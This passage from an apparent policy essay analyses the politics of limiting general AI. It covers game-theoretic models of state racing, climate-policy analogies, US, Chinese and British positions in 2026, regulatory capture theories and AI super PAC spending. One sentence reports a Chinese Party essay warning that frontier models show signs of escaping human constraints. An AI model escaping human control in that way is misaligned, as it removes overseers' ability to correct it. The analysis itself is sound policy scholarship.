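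| Tax revenue | Lose taxes on labs, suppliers and shareholders | Lose taxes on data centres or income from shares | Lose little directly |
| Military strength | Lose a lead, or the chance of one | Mostly depend on allies | Mostly depend on allies |
| Standing | Lose influence over countries that need their models | Matter less to the labs | May gain a say over stronger states |

A country that mainly buys AI would be as exposed to a catastrophe as the country that built the system, but it would give up much less under a limit, so it should find a limit more attractive. Early support for international rules roughly fits this. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB. None of these countries has a lab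 to match the leading ones, which are in the United States and China.

Ireland and Norway don't fit this pattern perfectly. Ireland relies heavily on American technology companies for tax revenue, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in most of the world's large listed companies, including Nvidia, so both have something to lose. But signing a declaration is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up general AI, so it is weak evidence of what any of these governments would accept in a treaty.

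### A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game

Labs may race even when they would all prefer a joint slowdown, and the same can be true of states. In the example below, two states each choose whether to build highly capable general AI or hold back. The payoffs are invented.

- Building brings a state 3 points of growth.
- A state that builds alone gains another 2 points by getting ahead, and the other state loses 2.
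- A catastrophe would cost each state 100 points, so every percentage point of risk costs each of them 1 point.
- One builder creates a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a second builder adds 2 percentage points.

If only one state builds, it gets 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the other gets −2 − 2 = −4. If both build, each gets 3 − 4 = −1.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 3 |
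| A builds | A: 3, B: −4 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A does better by building whatever B does. It gets 3 rather than 0 if B holds back, and −1 rather than −4 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up with −1, although both could have had 0 by holding back.

If the first builder creates a 6 per cent risk instead of 2 per cent, and a second builder still adds 2 percentage points, a state that builds alone gets 3 + 2 − 6 = −1 and the state that holds back gets −8. If both build, each gets −5.

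| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: −1 |
| A builds | A: −1, B: −8 | A: −5, B: −5 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (0 rather than −1). But if B builds, A still prefers to build (−5 rather than −8), because it faces the danger either way and building at least lets it get the growth and keep up. The outcome is therefore stable if both states hold back or if both build. This is called an assurance game because each state wants to hold back if it can be assured that the other will.

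### Beliefs that turn one game into the other

With these numbers, the game the two governments face depends on how much risk they think the first builder creates. If they put it below 1 per cent, both would rather build than hold back, so there is no dilemma. Between 1 and 5 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 5 per cent they are in an assurance game.

Restraint only works if both governments think the risk is too high. If A puts the risk at 6 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent, B will build regardless of what A does. A can predict this, and its best response is to build too, so it may race to build something it fears.

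A government's choice depends as much on the expected gain as on the danger. The upper threshold is 5 per cent because building while a rival holds back brings 5 points of growth and advantage. If a government thought that getting ahead was worth 40 points instead of 2, it would want to build in that situation unless it put the risk above 43 per cent.

A government may also trust its own labs more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own lab would create a 2 per cent risk and the other's a 6 per cent risk. Each then expects a payoff of 3 from building alone, −8 from holding back alone and −5 if both build. The total risk if both build is 8 per cent, as in the assurance game, but the states again face a prisoner's dilemma because each thinks building alone would be safe enough to be worthwhile.

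Even in an assurance game, a government needs some confidence in the other side. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, then with a 6 per cent risk

- holding back is worth −8 × (1 − *p*)
- building is worth −1 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*)

Holding back is better only if *p* is above 75 per cent. If the first builder created a 10 per cent risk instead, the threshold would be 37.5 per cent. So governments that take the danger more seriously need less trust to hold back.

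The terms a treaty needs depend on which game the governments are playing. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wants an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", as Roll Call reported. Inspections could be enough in an assurance game, since they let each government see that the other is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government that saw its rival holding back would still want to build, so the treaty would also need a penalty worth more than 3 points, perhaps the loss of access to advanced chips.

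Governments have more than the two choices in a prisoner's dilemma. They can slow down a little, or watch each other for a year before deciding. Repeating the game can also make cooperation possible, because a state that cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in the next. This works less well if a state that gets ahead once stays ahead permanently.

### The rival diagnosis from climate politics

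Both games treat a country as one player with one set of payoffs. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued that scholars of climate policy had overstated the importance of games like these. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with national elites, and concluded that distributive conflict within countries could explain the pattern of climate policy without any free-riding between countries.

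Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions from theories of collective action. The first was that governments would reciprocate, cutting emissions when others did and stopping when others stopped. The second was that governments would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and of whether such a treaty was in force.

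Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, two years before the United Nations climate convention was agreed. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting emissions, in 2001, but European governments stayed in it and opened a carbon market in 2005. When the United States left the later Paris Agreement in 2020, no other country left with it. American climate policy has also swung back and forth with changes of president, much faster than other countries' policies have changed. It seems to depend more on whether the domestic winners or losers from climate policy hold power than on what rival countries do.

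Aklin and Mildenberger also claimed, more modestly, that free-riding and distributive conflict often lead to the same observable behaviour. A government that refuses to cut emissions may fear that others will free-ride, or it may be protecting its coal companies and using foreign free-riders as an excuse.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two predictions, so the tests could not show whether free-riding matters. Suppose, for example, that ten identical countries share equally in the benefit of every emissions cut, wherever it is made. Each will keep cutting until the next cut costs it more than its own tenth of the benefit, so all ten act without a treaty. If the benefit of a further cut is always the same, none of them adjusts its cuts in response to the others. They are still free-riding, because each ignores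 the nine-tenths of the benefit that goes abroad. If the cost of each further cut also rises in proportion to the cuts already made, each country makes only a tenth of the cuts that would be best for the group.

Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right on this point. Finland's early tax doesn't refute free-riding, since Finland might have taxed carbon more heavily if it had cared as much about foreigners as about Finns. But if free-riding is compatible with early action and with indifference to other countries, it becomes much harder to detect. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) made this complaint in their response, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

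In many models of climate policy, cutting emissions is worth less to a country once others have cut a lot, so each country should do less when the others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found the opposite in records of climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. On average, a country passed at least one climate law in about a third of those years. If other countries had passed twice as many laws the year before, its chance of passing one was about 12 percentage points higher, or 19 points after adjusting for each country's long-run trend.

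Melnick treats these figures as correlations and does not claim that one country's laws caused another's. A fall in the price of solar panels, for instance, could have encouraged many governments at once. His explanation is that governments learn from each other. When a country invests heavily in clean energy, others see that it expects the investment to pay off and become more willing to try it. He also notes that distributive conflict at home is compatible with free-riding abroad, because domestic winners and losers may determine what a government wants, and the government may then free-ride on other countries in pursuing it.

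### What each diagnosis implies for AI

If rivalry between countries is the main obstacle to restricting general AI, one would expect governments to change their positions when they learn more about their rivals or about the danger. An American president who resisted a limit for fear of China should become more willing to accept one if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped developing the technology.

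If distributive conflict matters more, governments would probably change their positions in response to domestic events, such as an election, a fall in AI companies' value or a wave of job losses. Governments with weak AI industries and worried voters would probably restrict AI without waiting for a treaty. A president who resisted a limit for the sake of AI companies would probably keep resisting even if China stopped, but give a different reason.

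Some governments have already regulated AI alone. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for developers of the largest general models, although no global treaty required it. Aklin and Mildenberger found a similar pattern in climate policy. But both sets of rules leave general models on sale, and a government can gain from moderate safety rules at home whatever other countries do. These rules are therefore little evidence of whether any government would give up highly capable general AI alone.

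Free-riding and rivalry are probably more serious obstacles to a strict limit on AI than to climate policy. A country's emissions cuts help a little even if no other country makes any, and closing a coal plant doesn't give a rival a military advantage. A ban on general AI could give a rival that advantage, and it is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which the least restrictive country determines the outcome. So evidence that governments cut emissions without waiting for each other is only a limited reason to expect them to restrict AI that way.

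Learning from other countries' experience could also weaken support for a limit. If a country kept to narrow tools and its economy did well, other governments would learn that a limit does little economic harm. But if its neighbours grew much faster with general AI, they would learn that a limit holds back growth, and growth figures would not reflect the lower risk of catastrophe.

### The United States

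President Trump said at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America was well ahead of China and would stay there, Roll Call reported. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Nine days earlier he had said that people were warning of "things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning the AI race would help to deal with AI's risks.

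A state will build general AI whatever its rival does if it believes that the benefits are huge and that the danger is small and would be smaller still if the right country won. A president who believed this would see little appeal in a treaty offering inspections, since he would want to build even if he could see that China had stopped.

Trump was milder in November. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China, and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions, so he can't have softened because he thought China was holding back, even though his remarks sound like those of a government that would restrain itself if its rival did. Republican losses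 in the midterm elections, days before the interview, may explain the change better. The change was small. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### China

In the same month, on 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called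 this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

If China's leaders believe the essay, they may see an assurance game where Trump saw a race. But a warning alone can't prove that they do. In both games, a state that intends to build is better off if the other holds back (in the assurance game it gets −1 instead of −5), so it has a reason to emphasize the danger. The essay is more believable than a speech to foreigners would be, because Qiushi is written largely for the Party's own officials.

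The planned legislation is more concrete, but China also wants growth from AI, and it could set strict safety standards while its companies kept training larger models. A cap that foreign inspectors could check would be much better evidence that China was willing to limit AI development.

### Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that his country could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, hours after Trump had promised to resist such efforts, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

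The Prime Minister's Office describes four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these four promises forbids highly capable general AI. Burnham warned that systems able to build themselves without human control would be "a dangerous tipping point", but a country could keep all four, as worded, and continue towards such systems if it thought its controls were good enough. But Britain's own AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times'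 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Britain's interests help explain the gap between the warning and the proposal. Burnham wants AI to create jobs and drive growth, and in the same announcement he set up a cabinet committee to pursue its opportunities as well as manage its risks. He also wants to stay close to Washington. Burnham's speech to the United Nations included a new AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). That day, Britain had still not signed the Finnish-led declaration, which called for human control of AI and mandatory steps before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

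Britain has also decided to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense if the danger comes mostly from American and Chinese labs, which a British law could hardly reach. It also lets the government delay a dispute with companies it hopes will invest. The G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Britain would probably find it easier to get agreement on reporting incidents than on a limit, because a government with frontier labs would lose much less by sharing information than by giving up its lead.

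### Pausing alone

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The invented payoffs partly support this objection. If China kept building, a state that held back would do 3 points worse than if it had also built, both in the prisoner's dilemma (−4 rather than −1) and in the assurance game (−8 rather than −5). Holding back alone would be worthwhile only if a second builder added more than 5 percentage points of risk.

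Roll Call quotes Casar as replying that companies in other industries don't get to set rules according to their own tolerance for risk. That is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the worry about China. The bill does more to address it by requiring the new AI department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. But the pause would start whether or not those agreements had been reached.

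America's lead weakens the objection, because a country that is well ahead can pause for a while without falling behind. Trump himself says America leads "by a lot". But the lead helps less the longer the pause lasts, and the bill sets no end date.

American senators raised a similar objection to climate policy in 1997, when they voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound the United States without also setting new limits for developing countries. In 2015 China pledged that its emissions would peak by about 2030, but most Republican politicians still opposed American cuts. Some of them could fairly say that the pledge was too weak, but their position changed so little that foreign inaction was probably not their only reason. Companies that would lose from an AI pause likewise have a motive to keep citing China as a reason against it, whatever China does.

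A pause might also affect what people in other countries want. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries. Foreign governments' promises to act raised public support for ambitious climate policy only when the promises didn't depend on other countries acting too. If people respond to AI policy in the same way, an American pause would build more support abroad than an offer to pause once China agreed. But a pause could leave a country militarily exposed in a way that a climate pledge doesn't, and Chinese leaders can ignore public opinion more easily than elected governments can.

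## When regulation serves an organised interest

The argument from concentrated costs and diffuse benefits rests on the assumption that a limit on general AI would burden a few companies and benefit everyone else slightly. But regulation often enriches an organised group. If a limit on general AI did so, then by the same reasoning that group would lobby for it, and the public would fail to organise against it because each person would lose only a little.

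### Wilson's four kinds of politics

In *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 collection he edited, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and its benefits fall on few people or many. He thought each combination led to a different kind of politics. The examples below are American.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, which set unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: car safety standards |
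| Costs spread widely | Client politics: airline licensing that kept out new airlines | Majoritarian politics: the Sherman Act of 1890 against monopolies |

In client politics, an organised group wins a favour and the people who bear the burden hardly notice. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organise, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the public comes to think the law is worthwhile.

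According to claims 1 and 2, a limit on general AI falls under entrepreneurial politics, where costs are concentrated and benefits are diffuse. Wilson thought such laws could pass if a policy entrepreneur mobilised the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety. In 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate committee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Within months both chambers had passed federal safety standards without a dissenting vote. The car makers were few and rich, like AI labs, but the standards let them keep selling cars. They therefore had much less to lose than the labs would under the ban Sanders is campaigning for.

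### How a description changes the politics

Wilson's categories depend on what people believe about costs and benefits, whether or not they are right. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong (1982) notes that the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. General AI is such a case, so each side can describe the same law in the way that suits it, and voters have little evidence to correct either side.

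| Description of a narrow-only law | Who seems to pay | Who seems to gain | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety law | A few AI companies | Everyone | Entrepreneurial |
| A jobs law | A few AI companies | Unions and professions | Interest-group |
| A gift to incumbents | Customers and companies not yet founded | A few established labs | Client |
| A tax on every user | Everyone who uses AI | Everyone | Majoritarian |

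An AI company that opposes a law restricting general AI benefits from calling it a tax on users, because the company then appears to speak for a billion people instead of its shareholders. Other opponents can call the law a gift to incumbents, which makes its supporters look naive or bought. Supporters can emphasise either safety, which appeals to everyone but brings in few organised allies, or jobs, which appeals to fewer people who are better organised.

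*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by the political scientist Charles Cameron, keeps Wilson's four kinds of politics but sorts laws by whether supporters and opponents are organised. Cameron does this because, he argues, politics itself partly decides who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. His example of an unorganised group is the future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know who they are. The same is true of people whom a future AI system might kill.

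In Cameron's version, calling the law a safety measure or a tax on users makes little difference, because the labs are organised and the law's main supporters are not. Calling it a jobs law could make a real difference if unions and professional bodies then supported it, though they would probably want something in return. Cameron uses the term "judo politics" for when a side that expects to lose tries to change which groups are involved.

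### Regulation that an industry wants

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. He listed four favours an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

Barriers to competition are often worth more to an industry than cash. Stigler's example was quotas on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that entered the business.

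He tested the idea on trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Every state limited trucks' size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains between them.

Stigler compared truck weight limits in the 48 states. Trucks threatened railways more in states where trains carried freight shorter distances, and those states had stricter limits. For every 100 miles shorter the average rail journey was, the limit for four-wheeled trucks was about 2,900 pounds lower. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

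This is a correlation, and Stigler conceded that states may have built better roads because trucks were already useful there. But it suggests that an established industry can use a rule with a respectable purpose, here protecting roads, to hold back a new technology, and that the railways had less success where farmers, another organised group, wanted trucks.

Sam Peltzman made the theory more general in 1976. He assumed that a regulator sets a price *p* to win as much political support as possible. Support, *M*, rises with the industry's profit, *π*, and falls as the price rises. At the best price for the regulator, the support gained from a little more profit just equals the support lost from a slightly higher price:

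*M*<sub>π</sub> × *π*′(*p*) = −*M*<sub>p</sub>

Here *M*<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from one more unit of profit, *π*′(*p*) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and *M*<sub>p</sub>, which is negative, is the change in support when the price rises. The right-hand side is therefore positive, so profit must still be rising with the price. The regulator therefore sets a price below the one a monopolist would choose.

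Suppose profit is 100 − (*p* − 10)², so a monopolist would charge 10. If support equals profit minus 4*p*, the regulator chooses a price of 8. If consumers become angrier and support falls to profit minus 12*p*, the regulator chooses 4. On this theory, an industry usually gets some protection but rarely all it wants, and it gets less when the public cares more.

Stigler acknowledged that some regulation clearly hurts the regulated industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought such cases were exceptions. A ban on general AI would be one of them if judged only by its effect on the labs. It would fit his theory better if another industry had obtained it, as the railways obtained limits on trucks. DeLong reports that Wilson found the theory of industry control too simple, because ideas and professional standards also shape what regulators do.

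### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that some companies didn't oppose costly rules and even feared he would get rid of them. He explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

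The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers provide a motive that will last after the campaign ends. The two groups don't need to meet or approve of each other.

Such an alliance can change what a rule requires as well as help it pass. DeLong cites *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), a book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler about American pollution law. Many power stations could have cut their sulphur emissions cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from western states. Environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal supported rules that made new power stations install expensive cleaning equipment whatever coal they burned. The coal producers kept their market, and the country paid more than it needed to for cleaner air.

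Yandle's theory explains why a rule might pass, but it leaves open whether the rule is good. If alcohol was ruining families, closing the bars on Sundays might have helped them even though bootleggers profited. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count industry influence on a policy as regulatory capture only if the result is against the public interest. So two people who agree about who lobbied for a law may still disagree about whether it is capture, because they disagree about how dangerous general AI is.

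### The charge against the AI labs

R Street, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's theory to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and established labs as the bootleggers. It says most campaigners are sincere, but their warnings give cover to labs that want to raise their rivals' costs. Competition gives the labs a motive. R Street estimates that AI prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and several companies have taken turns in the lead. The labs also know far more about their models than regulators do, which helps them shape the rules.

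This shows that labs could gain from regulation, but not that they are behind the proposals R Street worries about. R Street's examples include bills that would let the government seize the assets of a company building superintelligence and proposals to stop data centre construction, both of which would hurt the largest labs most.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) gives a similar warning from a position more favourable to regulation, arguing that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and considering ways to reduce it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and prefers to rely on general laws about harm and contracts. He thinks technology-specific rules tend to bring concentrated benefits to companies like Google and diffuse costs to everyone else, which is the opposite of claims 1 and 2.

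In the autumn of 2026, after lab leaders began asking for regulation, politicians and commentators repeatedly accused them of seeking regulatory capture. On 30 November, Amodei published a plan that would require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block training or releases. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

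Sacks had already argued in September that labs don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is true, but a lab that slowed down alone would lose customers to those that didn't. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. Liability could work well for ordinary accidents, but it would do much less to deter a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and victims may not survive to sue.

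The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Amodei's plan partly fits this. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of his proposals, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the company already waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next. But the plan would legally require a wait at least four times as long, which would delay Anthropic further as well as its rivals.

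People who make accusations of regulatory capture can also benefit from them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations from companies that would benefit from weaker rules, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An investor in AI start-ups has good reason to portray any licensing scheme as a plot by established labs. That interest doesn't make the accusation false, just as Anthropic's interests don't make Amodei's warnings false.

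### What AI companies have lobbied for

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general AI. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and in two of those the expert doubted that it applied.

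One of the two doubted it because labs' products had not yet succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds, since labs now earn billions from them. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This reason is stronger, although it applies less to companies that adapt open-weight models instead of training their own.

The experts also described how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, such as telling politicians that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and 9 covered managing information, for instance by disclosing little about how a model works. In Europe, companies had tried to raise the compute threshold in the AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American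 AI policy.

A sample this small can't show how common each practice is, and the interviews predate the lab leaders' public requests for regulation. But Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public and are much less supportive in private. If so, capture is more likely to produce a law with strict-sounding aims and weak requirements. R Street itself suggests that some companies seek moderate rules to prevent harsher ones.

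A lab might also want rules that apply to its customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than having no standard. A suitable standard that applies to both companies improves safety and can improve performance.

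The labs' influence on the government has limits. When technology executives called for regulation in September 2026, Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). By October, lawmakers saw the leaders of AI companies as a "monumental political liability" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Amodei's November plan met a "chilly reception" outside his company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). This record counts against a crude reading of Stigler, in which industries can simply acquire the regulation they want. In Peltzman's terms, a politician now gains little support by helping the labs.

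### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published the day the suit was filed, quoted a demand that the labs stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

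American law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, but it lets them campaign together for a law. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against trucking companies. The subscribers' case is therefore probably weak if the lab leaders only asked the government to act, and stronger if they also agreed to slow down regardless of what the government did.

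A legal limit could restrain competition among the labs in ways that they can't lawfully agree to themselves. American cigarette companies were in a similar position in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The companies no longer had to outspend each other on the air, and broadcasters soon ran far fewer of the anti-smoking messages that had accompanied the advertisements.

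AI labs spend huge sums trying to overtake each other, so they could profit from a rule that stopped them all from training larger models but let them keep selling the ones they had. Labs that supported such a rule might do so for profit or to prevent a catastrophe, and their public statements would probably sound much the same either way.

### Licences, caps and bans

Licensing could protect the leading labs because many of its costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose safety cases and audits cost each developer $200 million a year. Anthropic, with recent annualised revenue of $68 billion, would spend 0.3 per cent of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $500 million would spend 40 per cent, and might give up. If the reduced competition let Anthropic charge 1 per cent more without losing customers, it would gain $680 million a year, more than three times its compliance costs.

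A company gains nothing from protection against competitors if its main product is banned. The charge of regulatory capture therefore fits the lab leaders' own proposals much better than it fits a strict law that allows only narrow AI.

A compute cap like Aguirre's falls between the two. The leading labs would save money on training, but they could no longer stay ahead by building larger models. Their rivals could reach the cap and then compete on price, so the leaders would gain much more if the government also limited the number of licences.

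The politics of the Sanders-Casar bill could change after it passed. The fight over its ban and pause would be mainly about safety, but once the new department began to issue charters, existing labs would have the most expertise to offer it and the most to gain from keeping competitors out. However, Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour an industry's smaller companies more than the market does. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. Congress might also insist on easier terms for small AI developers, which would weaken the existing labs' protection from competition but could let some dangerous systems through.

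### Who would profit from a ban

If the leading labs would lose from a ban, other organised groups could still be its bootleggers.

| Group | What it could gain from a ban on general AI | How it might want to change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI companies with their own models | Less competition | Define "narrow" loosely enough to cover their next products |
| Licensed professions | Slower automation of their work | Restrict narrow tools too |
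| Owners of books, music and film | Fewer machine-made substitutes | Require payment for training data |
| Labs behind in the race | Time to catch up | Set the cap above their own models and let it expire |

The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, is more worried about threatened professions than about the labs. He observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Lawyers, teachers, health workers and media companies are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics, and AI threatens their incomes. Ball thinks a central AI regulator would give them a single "chokepoint" at which to slow the technology. They might, for example, get the regulator to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competed with their work.

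Ball has a point about their strength. If general AI cost America's 1.3 million lawyers an average of $20,000 a year each, they would lose $26 billion a year in total. One lawyer's stake would be far too small to fund a campaign, but lawyers need a licence to work, and many states make them join a bar association. Such associations have the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups needed to organise.

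Lawyers would have little reason to support a law that allows only narrow AI, because a narrow tool that drafts contracts takes the same work from them as a general one. They would probably press for limits on both, or settle for a rule that a lawyer must approve every contract. Limits on both would take away useful tools that pose little risk of catastrophe, while the approval rule would protect lawyers' fees and leave general AI as dangerous as before.

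A law that permits only narrow AI may also do little to protect owners of creative work. It would allow a system that only composes music, and a musician might lose as much work to that system as to a general model. Many owners mainly want payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If labs start paying regular royalties, the owners who receive them will have a reason to keep general models legal.

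Labs that are behind would gain most from a temporary pause. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and that July he launched his own lab, xAI. Musk had warned about AI for years, so he may well have meant what he signed. But a halt would also have given xAI time to catch up, and a lab has much less reason to support a limit once it has caught up.

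Of the ban's organised supporters, the specialist companies could distort it most dangerously. Each would want an exemption for its own products, which tend to become more general as companies add features. A regulator that granted enough exemptions could end up permitting the systems the law was meant to prevent. Restrictions that professions won on narrow tools would mostly make the law more expensive, though patients and other users might then turn against it.

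A compute cap leaves less room for this kind of bargaining. A company can't escape it by calling its model narrow, and lawyers can't easily use it against a small program that drafts contracts. Companies can still lobby over the number, as they did in Europe. But the public can follow a number more easily than a long definition with exemptions, and campaigners would notice if it rose.

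## What American elections in 2026 showed

On 3 November 2026, halfway through President Trump's term, Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. AI companies and their investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, so they are a rough test of claims 3 and 4. If small groups with large stakes organise best, the industry should have faced little organised opposition. If laws follow organised pressure, its money should at least have helped to elect candidates it favoured. But a rival network roughly matched the industry's spending, and neither network's spending achieved much in close races.

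### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported.

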